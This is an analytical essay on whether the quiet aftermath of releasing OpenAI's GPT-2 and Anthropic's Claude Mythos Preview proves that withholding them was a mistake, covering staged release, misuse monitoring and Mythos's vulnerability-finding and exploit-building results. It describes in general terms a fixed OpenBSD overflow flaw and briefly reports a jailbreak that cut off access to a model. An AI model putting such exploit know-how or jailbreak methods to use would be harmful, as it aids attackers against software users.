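# Whether an uneventful release shows that an AI developer was wrong to withhold a model

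## What is the dispute about?

Developers of large AI models usually sell them or offer them for download soon after training ends. A few times, a developer has instead withheld a finished model, keeping it in-house or giving it only to selected users, because it feared that others would use it to do harm. Two cases are well documented. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text it receives, and held back the full version for nine months. OpenAI said it could imagine malicious uses that included misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it to about 50 organisations but not to the public, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s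 unreleased AI model* reports that no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public in the years between.

In both cases the developer later released the model, or a version with added safeguards, to the public, and critics pointed out that the feared harm had not occurred. They take this as proof of a false alarm. Defenders answer that a precaution should be judged by what people knew at the time.

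Much of the argument concerns how a model is released. Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. A developer that publishes the file has released the model with open weights. It cannot undo the release, because it cannot control the copies other people make. A developer can also keep the file and let people use the model over the internet, which allows it to watch for misuse and cut off access. Staged release means releasing a model in steps, with checks in between. Each step can introduce a larger version of the model. Shevlane, in an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, uses the term for OpenAI's gradual release of more and more capable versions of GPT-2. Each step can also give more people access, starting with a few testers.

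### The exchange of March 2025

Six years after GPT-2, OpenAI and one of the people who had worked on its release disagreed publicly about what the episode meant. The dispute was prompted by OpenAI's statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a person. In the discontinuous view, AI goes from solving toy problems to changing the world in one jump. A developer can only practise for that moment beforehand, so it treats today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it took this approach to GPT-2. In the continuous view, which OpenAI now holds, each system is a little more useful than the last, and the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one and learn from how people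 use it. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history, and Nolan (2025) collected his objections in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage denied that any part of the GPT-2 decision rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which he considered iterative deployment before the company adopted the name, and that many security experts had thanked it for the caution. In a remark reported by TechCrunch, he also asked what evidence showed that the caution had been disproportionate given what was known at the time. He granted that, in hindsight, releasing the model at once would probably have been fine.

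The dispute is mostly about whether to judge the decision to withhold a model ex ante or ex post. Judging a decision ex ante means judging it by what the decision-maker knew, or could have found out, at the time. Judging it ex post means also using what has come to light since. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money ex post, but few people would call the purchase foolish.

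Brundage's word "disproportionate" is not in the passage as it now stands on OpenAI's site, but it is in the version Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critique of the same document: "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". Mowshowitz's quotation also lacks the word "initially" before "didn't release", and he lists a principle called "Shared Responsibility" where OpenAI's page now has "Community effort". With this many differences, he seems more likely to have quoted an earlier version of the page than to have copied it carelessly. But this has not been confirmed from a dated earlier copy, and Nolan was already quoting "outsized" on 7 March 2025, so any edit must have come very early.

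Both "disproportionate" and "outsized" mean that the caution was too great, though "outsized" is softer. The phrase "apparent power", which appears in both versions, is more interesting. People can judge at the time how powerful a system appears, so OpenAI's sentence, read literally, is a claim about 2019, that the caution exceeded what the model seemed to call for even then. The passage doesn't mention that nothing bad happened afterwards. But Nolan understandably took OpenAI to be arguing that its old worries had proved overblown, since a reader in 2025 knows how weak GPT-2 was and will think of the outcome without being reminded. Brundage's question is the right one to ask about the literal claim, and OpenAI's passage doesn't answer it. The passage attributes the caution to a mistaken picture of progress but gives no evidence that the caution was excessive.

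The historical record gives each side some support. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted at the time in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), called the decision an experiment, added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and said that AI researchers would eventually have to work out norms for what to publish. This was partly a rehearsal for later models, which fits OpenAI's talk of practising, but one can rehearse for a danger that approaches slowly as well as for a sudden jump. Brundage's account of growing confidence predates 2025. Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*, from his time at OpenAI, already described the company as gaining the confidence to release the largest GPT-2 in November 2019. But he is a participant defending his own work, and his word alone can't settle why his colleagues acted as they did.

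Mowshowitz sided with Brundage. In 2019, he argued, critics wanted the full GPT-2 released immediately as an open model, when nobody understood what its effects would be. He conceded that it turned out to have no effect, but said the purpose of going step by step is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still switch it off. "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight," he said. However, OpenAI could not have switched off the smaller versions of GPT-2, because it had published their weights. Staging the release let it decide later whether to release the next larger version. Mowshowitz himself separates open from closed iterative deployment, and says a developer can responsibly move much faster when it keeps control of the model, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

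Anyone can now outdo GPT-2 cheaply, but the dispute over withholding it still matters for later models. Brundage feared it would shift the burden of proof. If people conclude from GPT-2 that those who worried were alarmists, the next person who worries will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone will hold a release. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning by release works best when each model differs little from the one before, and that OpenAI's next systems might differ a lot. The fact that GPT-2 was harmless is weak evidence about a model that can do things GPT-2 could not.

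OpenAI's document is less one-sided than its passage on GPT-2 suggests. OpenAI also wrote there that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might someday limit a model to trusted users or release only a model's outputs. That is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos about a year later. In a later statement OpenAI went further, calling for "extreme caution" and promising to hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. So the company never gave up the option of withholding a model, and the dispute was over whether it had been right to do so in 2019.

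### "Scare, hype, release"

In June 2026 Anthropic put a Mythos model on general sale with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus drew the conclusion from this release that Brundage had resisted for GPT-2. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a long-standing critic of the large AI companies.

Marcus recalled that two months earlier Anthropic had said Mythos was too dangerous to release and had held hushed meetings in Washington. Newspapers panicked, and the company's valuation leapt. Since then, he wrote, the world had not ended, just as he had told his readers it wouldn't. Then, as business customers were starting to limit their spending on AI, Anthropic stopped treating the model as too dangerous, "tacked some guardrails on" and sold it to anyone who would pay. Marcus contrasted this with the company's professed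 reluctance to race. It had once said it would not work on frontier models, and it had called for an option to pause that he thought it would almost certainly never use by itself. He also noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all later at Anthropic, had helped write the GPT-2 announcement. He concluded that the same people had been using the same tactic for seven years: frighten the public, collect the attention, and release the model anyway.

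This argument relies on motive and pattern, and the pattern deserves some weight. A company's warning is weaker evidence of danger if the company gains from giving it. A second warning from some of the same people, followed by a second release, is what we would expect if the warnings were marketing, but also if they were sincere and the precautions were temporary, as OpenAI's staged release was. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at what changed between April and June. Marcus mentions the change, the guardrails, but dismisses it with his choice of verb. If the guardrails are effective, "too dangerous in April" and "fit to sell in June" can both be true, since they describe different products. If the guardrails are ineffective, Marcus has a strong case, but his post contains no evidence about whether they work.

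Marcus was also writing at the time of the launch, so he was responding to Anthropic reversing itself, not to an uneventful release. The public did not have the model during the two months that had passed without catastrophe. Those months can count against anyone who predicted catastrophe from Mythos merely existing, or from 50 organisations using it, but they are very little evidence of what an open launch in April would have done. The days after the launch were not entirely uneventful either. According to Slow Takes, a weekly AI podcast, a government decision cut off access to Claude Fable 5, the model Anthropic had just launched, after three days because of one potential jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). This doesn't show that anyone came to harm, but it makes "nothing happened" an odd description of the release.

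When Nolan asked about OpenAI's 2025 document, Marcus called it marketing too, and "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without proper testing first. It would therefore be unfair to read him as an opponent of caution. His two complaints are consistent if he is accusing the companies of insincerity, of warning about danger or releasing models depending on which benefits them. That is a serious charge, but it is different from saying that Mythos was harmless.

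### Four ways for a warning to be wrong

People who say that a warning "was wrong" may mean any of these:

1. The claim about capability was false: the model could not do what the developer said it could.
2. The probability of harm was too high, whether the developer stated a figure or only implied one by its tone.
3. The decision to withhold was bad, given what the developer knew and what waiting would cost.
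4. The announcement was misleading: it left the public believing something the developer had no good grounds for.

A made-up case shows that a laboratory can be right to delay a release even if it overestimates the risk and makes untested claims in public. The laboratory's tests confirm that its new model can write working attacks on common software. It estimates a 5% chance that an immediate release would lead to a serious attack within the year, while a better-informed outsider would say 1%. The attack would do 500 units of damage. Waiting three months while software companies repair the flaws would lose 2 units of use and, we assume, remove the risk. The expected loss from releasing at once is 0.05 × 500 = 25 units on the laboratory's estimate and 0.01 × 500 = 5 on the outsider's, so waiting leads to a smaller loss on either. However, the laboratory claims in its press release that the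 model could shut down the power grid, which nobody tested. Three months later it releases the model, and no attack follows.

The capability claim here was true, the probability was five times too high, the decision to wait was good and the announcement was misleading. If a rival had already published an equally capable model with open weights, the laboratory's own release would have added almost no harm. Waiting would then have lost 2 units and prevented almost nothing, so it would have been a bad decision even though the capability claim was still true.

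When discussing real cases, people often shift from one of these meanings to another. For Mythos, the capability claim has the most support. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts the two episodes on this point, saying that this time there was "real evidence on the table", in the form of thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The experts in Scientific American agreed that the capabilities mattered, but some rejected the most alarming claims based on them. These views are consistent because the alarming claims are forecasts about the world, which also depend on who gets the model and how fast others repair their software.

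A forecast of harm can be wrong about the timing or the kind of harm, as well as about its severity. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, looking back on GPT-2, borrows a finance saying about how long markets can stay irrational to argue that one can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Such a warning overstates the risk from this year's model but may be about right for a later one. After two years of selling access to its later models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Whether a warning that named the wrong misuse counts as refuted or as half right depends on how precisely the developer worded it.

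Marcus's charge is mainly about Anthropic's announcement. To support it, he would need to compare what Anthropic told the public in April with what it knew then, and a calm summer reveals neither. Brundage was defending OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, which also has to be judged by the evidence available at the time. Anyone judging it now has to work against hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Brundage's concession that an immediate release would probably have been fine therefore does little to weaken his case. His case could fail if evidence showed that, by February 2019, OpenAI already had good reason to think that GPT-2 was harmless or that waiting would do more damage than it could prevent.

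## What did OpenAI warn about GPT-2, and what followed?

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, published on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, was milder than its reputation. The company listed four malicious uses it could "imagine": writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or money). It added that there might be others it couldn't yet anticipate. It also listed uses it welcomed, such as writing assistants and better translation.

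OpenAI did not estimate the probability, size or timing of any of the four harms. The only deadline in its post was a promise to discuss its strategy again in six months. Its firmest claim, that systems generating text, images, audio and video were together reducing the cost of fake content and disinformation campaigns, could be true even if nobody ever misused GPT-2.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word by training on 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI was also open about the model's weaknesses. It usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. On topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, it wrote reasonable text about half the time. It did badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. But after OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews (trained it further on that narrower set of texts), it could write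 reviews for a given star rating and product category. Fake reviews are an obvious misuse, so this was the closest the post came to demonstrating harm.

OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. It also said it was "not sure" the decision was right. OpenAI gave no numerical estimate of the risk, so a critic who wants to show that it overestimated the risk has to infer a figure from the tone of the post and from the decision itself.

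### Who said "too dangerous to release"?

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's February announcement or in the posts it published with the later releases in August and November. The press used versions of it from the day of the announcement. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed the judgement to OpenAI, then gave the company's milder statement that it was worried about misuse. The Hustle made the same claim in its headline, *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release*, but the article quotes a conditional statement from Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director: "if this technology matures, it could be used for disinformation or propaganda."

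The Next Web traced the confusion to an email that OpenAI sent to selected journalists before the announcement. About half of it was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general, and reporters merged the two. OpenAI later said it had not meant to suggest that it was withholding a model it knew to be dangerous. It said it was unsure whether the model was safe, and was more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2. The Next Web thought that OpenAI had manipulated the press, intentionally or not. The timing made things worse because people were already anxious about deepfakes (fabricated images and videos of real people), according to IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language*.

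The "too dangerous" headline was crude but not invented, since a company that holds back a model because of "concerns about malicious applications" has decided that the risk is too great to take for now. But the headline left out OpenAI's doubt. "Too dangerous" sounds like the result of an investigation, while OpenAI had reported that it didn't know. The fact that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless refutes the headline, but not OpenAI's statement that it was unsure.

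### What people at OpenAI were thinking

The best source on this is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff between 2019 and 2021. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered colleagues trying out the model during 2018 and wondering whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become. He shared samples with colleagues, noting which ones the model had produced on the first attempt, and they grew more worried.

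As far as Shevlane's interviews show, OpenAI assessed the risk before the announcement by relying on the reactions of people who knew the technology, who played with the model and were alarmed. Their alarm is real evidence about capability, because they could see that the text was better than anything earlier models had written, but it is weak evidence about harm, which depends on whether propagandists and spammers would want such a tool and could make it work. In April 2019 one of Cameron's colleagues told him that the policy team did not have nearly enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions.

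Two other motives had little to do with how dangerous GPT-2 was. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding it was also "a symbolic thing". He expected progress to speed up, and thought that if AI researchers didn't start changing their publication habits while it still seemed a bit of a joke, they wouldn't be ready when it became important. The other motive concerned Google, whose researchers had published a post on a related model in January 2019 and listed generating realistic long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others concluded that Google would soon release something similar in the ordinary way, and they wanted to frame the subject first.

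These motives support both sides of the later dispute. If OpenAI was partly setting a precedent, the precedent could be worth having even if GPT-2 was harmless, and an uneventful release is little evidence against that. Some supporters of the delay held this view. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build very capable AI safely, told Shevlane that he hadn't expected the direct effects of release to be very bad, and valued the delay for the norms it might establish. But critics who sensed that OpenAI was using GPT-2 to make a point were correct, and OpenAI had presented the precedent and the danger together in its announcement without saying how much each had influenced the decision.

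### The argument outside

Many researchers in the field saw no reason to withhold GPT-2. One joked on Twitter that it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now." The test measures perplexity, roughly how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 17.5 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, against an earlier record of 18.3. But on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict its last word, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, emphasised the LAMBADA result in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* because it measures the long-range coherence that a fake article needs. Both comparisons are accurate, and their relative importance depends on which harm is being considered.

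Zelikman was answering an appeal in the same magazine for OpenAI to publish the model. His main fear was astroturfing, in which a few people pose as a crowd of ordinary supporters. When someone flooded an American regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording revealed the fraud. Writing varied comments by hand is slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce them at almost no cost. The model's lapses of logic did not reassure him, because fake news only has to repeat roughly what its headline claims.

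People who favoured release often compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had taught the public to distrust photographs. Zelikman replied that people can treat photographs as optional evidence but communicate almost entirely in words, so a general distrust of text would do much more harm. He admitted that the governments and companies with most to gain from GPT-2 could build their own, and he expected a copy to be online within months anyway. He still thought the delay gave lawmakers a chance to act, and that it was better to practise making these decisions on a low-stakes model.

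Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, set out the opposite case in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, though he didn't fully endorse it. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he estimated that a copy would need about 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard considered election interference by a foreign government the most likely serious abuse, and such a government could easily pay $100,000, while small organisations could not. Withholding the model would therefore do least to stop the most dangerous users, and it would deprive many others of the tool they needed to recognise and answer machine-written propaganda.

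But Howard also saw value in a warning. Researchers who find a security flaw are expected to help the people affected prepare before publishing the details, and an attack without that notice is called a zero-day. Howard didn't want zero-days to become normal in AI, and he thought a delay of even a couple of months would give people time to prepare. His conclusion about whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

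Rowan Zellers, who led a University of Washington project on machine-written news, was more certain. He told Shevlane that the biggest danger lay in not releasing such models, because researchers would then have no defence ready when an adversary built a better one. His team had shown that a model that writes fake news can also learn to detect it. Shevlane doubted that detection would be enough, because websites would have to pay to run everything through a detector, their users would have to accept it, and detection would stop working if machine text became indistinguishable from human text.

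Howard and Zelikman disagreed about releasing GPT-2, but both expected people to misuse it. Howard wrote, "I'm sure it will be used maliciously." Zelikman predicted that if anyone published a complete model of this kind, forums such as Reddit would fill with realistic fake posts. OpenAI published GPT-2 nine months later, and even the defenders of its caution don't claim that this happened. The unimpressed researchers made the best forecasts. Some of them argued that GPT-2's output was too unreliable to help a propagandist, which anyone could have checked in February because OpenAI had reported how often the model failed.

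### Nine months of releases

OpenAI published the four sizes of GPT-2 in order.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to everyone | Published alongside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | A first technical report and a standard contract for sharing models with researchers |
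| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text and an updated report |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.)

In November OpenAI called this its "original staged release plan", which makes it sound more settled than it was. The February post contains no schedule and no promise to release the larger versions. Shevlane notes that the partial release looked permanent at first, and that OpenAI clarified only in May that it intended to proceed in stages. This matters a little for the later dispute, because the step-by-step deployment Brundage defends took shape after the decision to withhold.

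In its May update, OpenAI explained why it was releasing the next size, the 355-million-parameter version. It judged that the risk of misuse was higher than for the smallest version but much lower than for the full model, and that many others could already train something similar. It gave selected partners access to the two largest versions to study them. By August it said that a worrying finding from a partner, or malicious use of the 774-million version, might still stop the full release, but it did not say how much misuse would be enough.

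### What the studies found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collects results from OpenAI and its partners. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In an early round that used hand-picked samples, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said in August that results like these made it more cautious.

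The Cornell researchers then replaced the human editor with a script that chose the samples, which is closer to how a spammer would work. They asked readers about clarity, accuracy and believability, and combined the answers into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI saw the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model, since releasing it would add little to what people could already do with the 774-million version.

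This argument is sound for the last step, but it takes the previous step as given. The score rose 0.65 points between the 355-million and 774-million-parameter models, more than three times the final rise of 0.19, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter model. A developer that compares each release only with the one before can make a large total change through steps that each look small. The scores also measure what people believe in a survey, and a persuasive article harms nobody until someone distributes it to readers.

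A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt the model. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four separate collections of writing, by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadist Islamists and anarchists. They had no direct measure of ideology, so they identified the words distinctive of each version's output and checked whether the texts formed separate clusters by topic. They concluded that GPT-2 picked up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly and could write consistent propaganda for it. The claim about capability therefore held up, but the study wasn't designed to find out whether any extremist group wanted a machine to write its propaganda.

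Solaiman and colleagues also reported that OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, in a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. That accuracy is less useful on most websites, because people write nearly everything there. Suppose that a machine wrote 1% of a million posts, and that the detector is wrong about 5% of both human and machine posts. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are human. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written. In August OpenAI had said that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Short texts, which make up most of social media, were harder to classify, and fine-tuning the model made its output harder to detect.

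### How OpenAI looked for misuse

People remember the November post for its fourth finding, that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". How informative this is depends on where the company had looked for misuse.

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, and talked to security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers by skill. Some were amateurs with few resources, and others could program well enough to build a spam tool. The most capable were advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups, often working for a state, that pursue a target for a long time.

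OpenAI found people on forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few who announced plans to do so. These people seemed to understand little about machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI attributed most of it to press coverage. By November, some people had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but there was no sign that anyone had written code to do it. It was still difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages reliably without a person checking them. OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was "not as immediate as we previously thought".

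This 2019 statement is OpenAI's clearest admission in the record that it had overestimated something. OpenAI learned this by releasing small versions and watching what happened, so the admission doesn't prove that OpenAI should have known it in February. But it does support the researchers who had called the model too unreliable to be useful.

The monitoring could reveal much less about states. Solaiman and colleagues thought the most capable groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it did not know the results. The monitoring would also have missed a competent spammer who worked alone and stayed off the forums, and because the text was so hard to detect, nobody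 could count on catching the output.

OpenAI made its "so far" statement on the day it released the full model. The statement therefore covers nine months in which the public had only smaller versions from OpenAI, although other groups had released comparable models by the autumn. It isn't evidence of how people used the largest GPT-2 afterwards. The evidence about later use is mostly that nobody has produced a notable case of misuse in the years since. Brundage would have had every reason to cite one in 2025, but he conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine. Large and effective campaigns tend to come to light eventually, so the lack of a known case is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 didn't cause one, but poor evidence about small frauds, where people could have used GPT-2 without anyone tracing the text.

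### Did the harms come later?

OpenAI's forecast was always partly about GPT-2's successors. Clark had spoken of what might happen if the technology matured. In November OpenAI said that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent. Solaiman and colleagues expected that someone would eventually build an easy public interface for producing text in bulk, which would let unskilled people do what only programmers could do with GPT-2. They called this a substantial threat and said its timing was hard to predict.

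OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, came in 2020 and had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and let people use the model over the internet. One member of staff told Shevlane that this followed up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". OpenAI could vet the developers who built products on the model and scan the text going in and out. It later reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, but this report described abuse of these later models, which OpenAI could see because the text passed through its own computers. It couldn't monitor GPT-2 in this way because people ran that model on their own computers. Some of the difference between GPT-2's clean record and the record of its successors may therefore come from how closely anyone could monitor their use.

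If a propagandist uses a much stronger model to run a thousand fake accounts, that supports what Clark said about where the technology was heading. It doesn't show that GPT-2 could have been used the same way, or that holding it back for nine months was worthwhile. Even for the claim about direction, finding machine-written propaganda wouldn't be enough, because the harms OpenAI named were deception and abuse on a large scale. Investigators would also need to show that the text reached people and misled them, or that it let someone run a campaign they couldn't have afforded with human writers.

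The quiet years after 2019 are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because GPT-2 was both public and worth misusing for only a short time. Howard thought it would cost about $100,000 to build a GPT-2. By 2024, according to Willison, training a model of that class cost around $20, and much larger ones were free to download. A spammer with that choice has no reason to use GPT-2, so its harmlessness in recent years is mainly a sign that it is obsolete.

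Clark's own verdict in 2024 was that one can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong. That is kind to OpenAI but not unreasonable. The company had never said when it expected the harms to arrive, but people could infer urgency from its decision to hold the model back in February 2019, and that urgency proved mistaken.

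## What did Anthropic warn about Claude Mythos Preview, and what followed?

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview much more thoroughly than OpenAI had tested GPT-2 but, like OpenAI, it warned the public without estimating how likely the harm was. It published the warning on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to supply the model to people who defend software against attack.

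A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a program or set of inputs that takes advantage of one, for example to crash a machine or take control of it. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks the model had found thousands that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

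Anthropic feared that, without safeguards, people would use such models to make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive". It said that banks, hospitals and power grids run on software with undiscovered flaws, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It did not say how many more attacks to expect, and it was vague about timing. It wrote that "it will not be long" before such capabilities spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that defending the world's software might take years.

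The warning was largely a forecast about other companies' models. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public but could not stop rivals from building something similar, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained the reasoning in a technical post the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier tools for finding bugs had done. In the short run, they thought attackers might gain more if developers released such models carelessly, and they warned that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". A calm year would hardly contradict this forecast, although a bad year followed by safer software would fit it well.

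Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

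### What outsiders could check

Anthropic described three flaws that developers had already fixed, so anyone could inspect both the flaw and the fix. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which parts have arrived and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD did not properly check where a reported range started. An attacker could report a start so far outside the valid range that the sender's arithmetic overflowed, like an odometer rolling over to zero. OpenBSD then treated that start as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

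Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but they noted that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the bug, but the researchers did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. The third finding was more serious. Mythos Preview had combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

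Outsiders had to rely more on Anthropic's word for the results on exploits. Anthropic reported that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attack to one part of the program, so these exploits alone would not have given an attacker control of someone's computer. Anthropic also reported that engineers without security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete exploit. If that is typical, attackers no longer need the rare skills that had limited the number of serious attacks.

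Over 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unrepaired in April, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some, it instead published a hash, a short code computed from a file. When Anthropic releases the file, anyone can compute the code and confirm that the company had that exact file in April. Until then a hash proves very little, and the researchers conceded that the files could be empty. They promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

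The count of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and gave the same severity rating in 89% of cases. The company calculated that, if the remaining reports were equally accurate, the model had found more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. VulnCheck, a security company, later questioned whether the flaws were as severe as the model's ratings implied. It noted that a project's maintainers can judge whether an attacker could reach a faulty component and whether someone had already found the flaw.

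By late May, Anthropic had reported in the first update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It had also opened a public dashboard for flaws in open-source software. The dashboard's figures for 22 May, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, show that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew that developers had repaired 97, or about 6%. Anthropic said that people could not verify and repair flaws as fast as AI found them. That is plausible for volunteer projects, but the figure would be just as low if maintainers doubted that the findings were urgent.

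### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two abilities. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, into one score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, so at the previous rate of progress a model this good would have been expected around November. The 90% confidence interval was wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even 3 months would be a real jump.

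The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more high and critical vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. Epoch AI pointed out that Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one.

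Mythos Preview's weakest result was on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on the code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched any better than the earlier tools. There may have been little left to find, because curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and most software has been checked much less. The result still counts against the impression that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in any program.

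These doubts hardly affect Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. The independent evidence is also strongest for this ability.

### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published its first results in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

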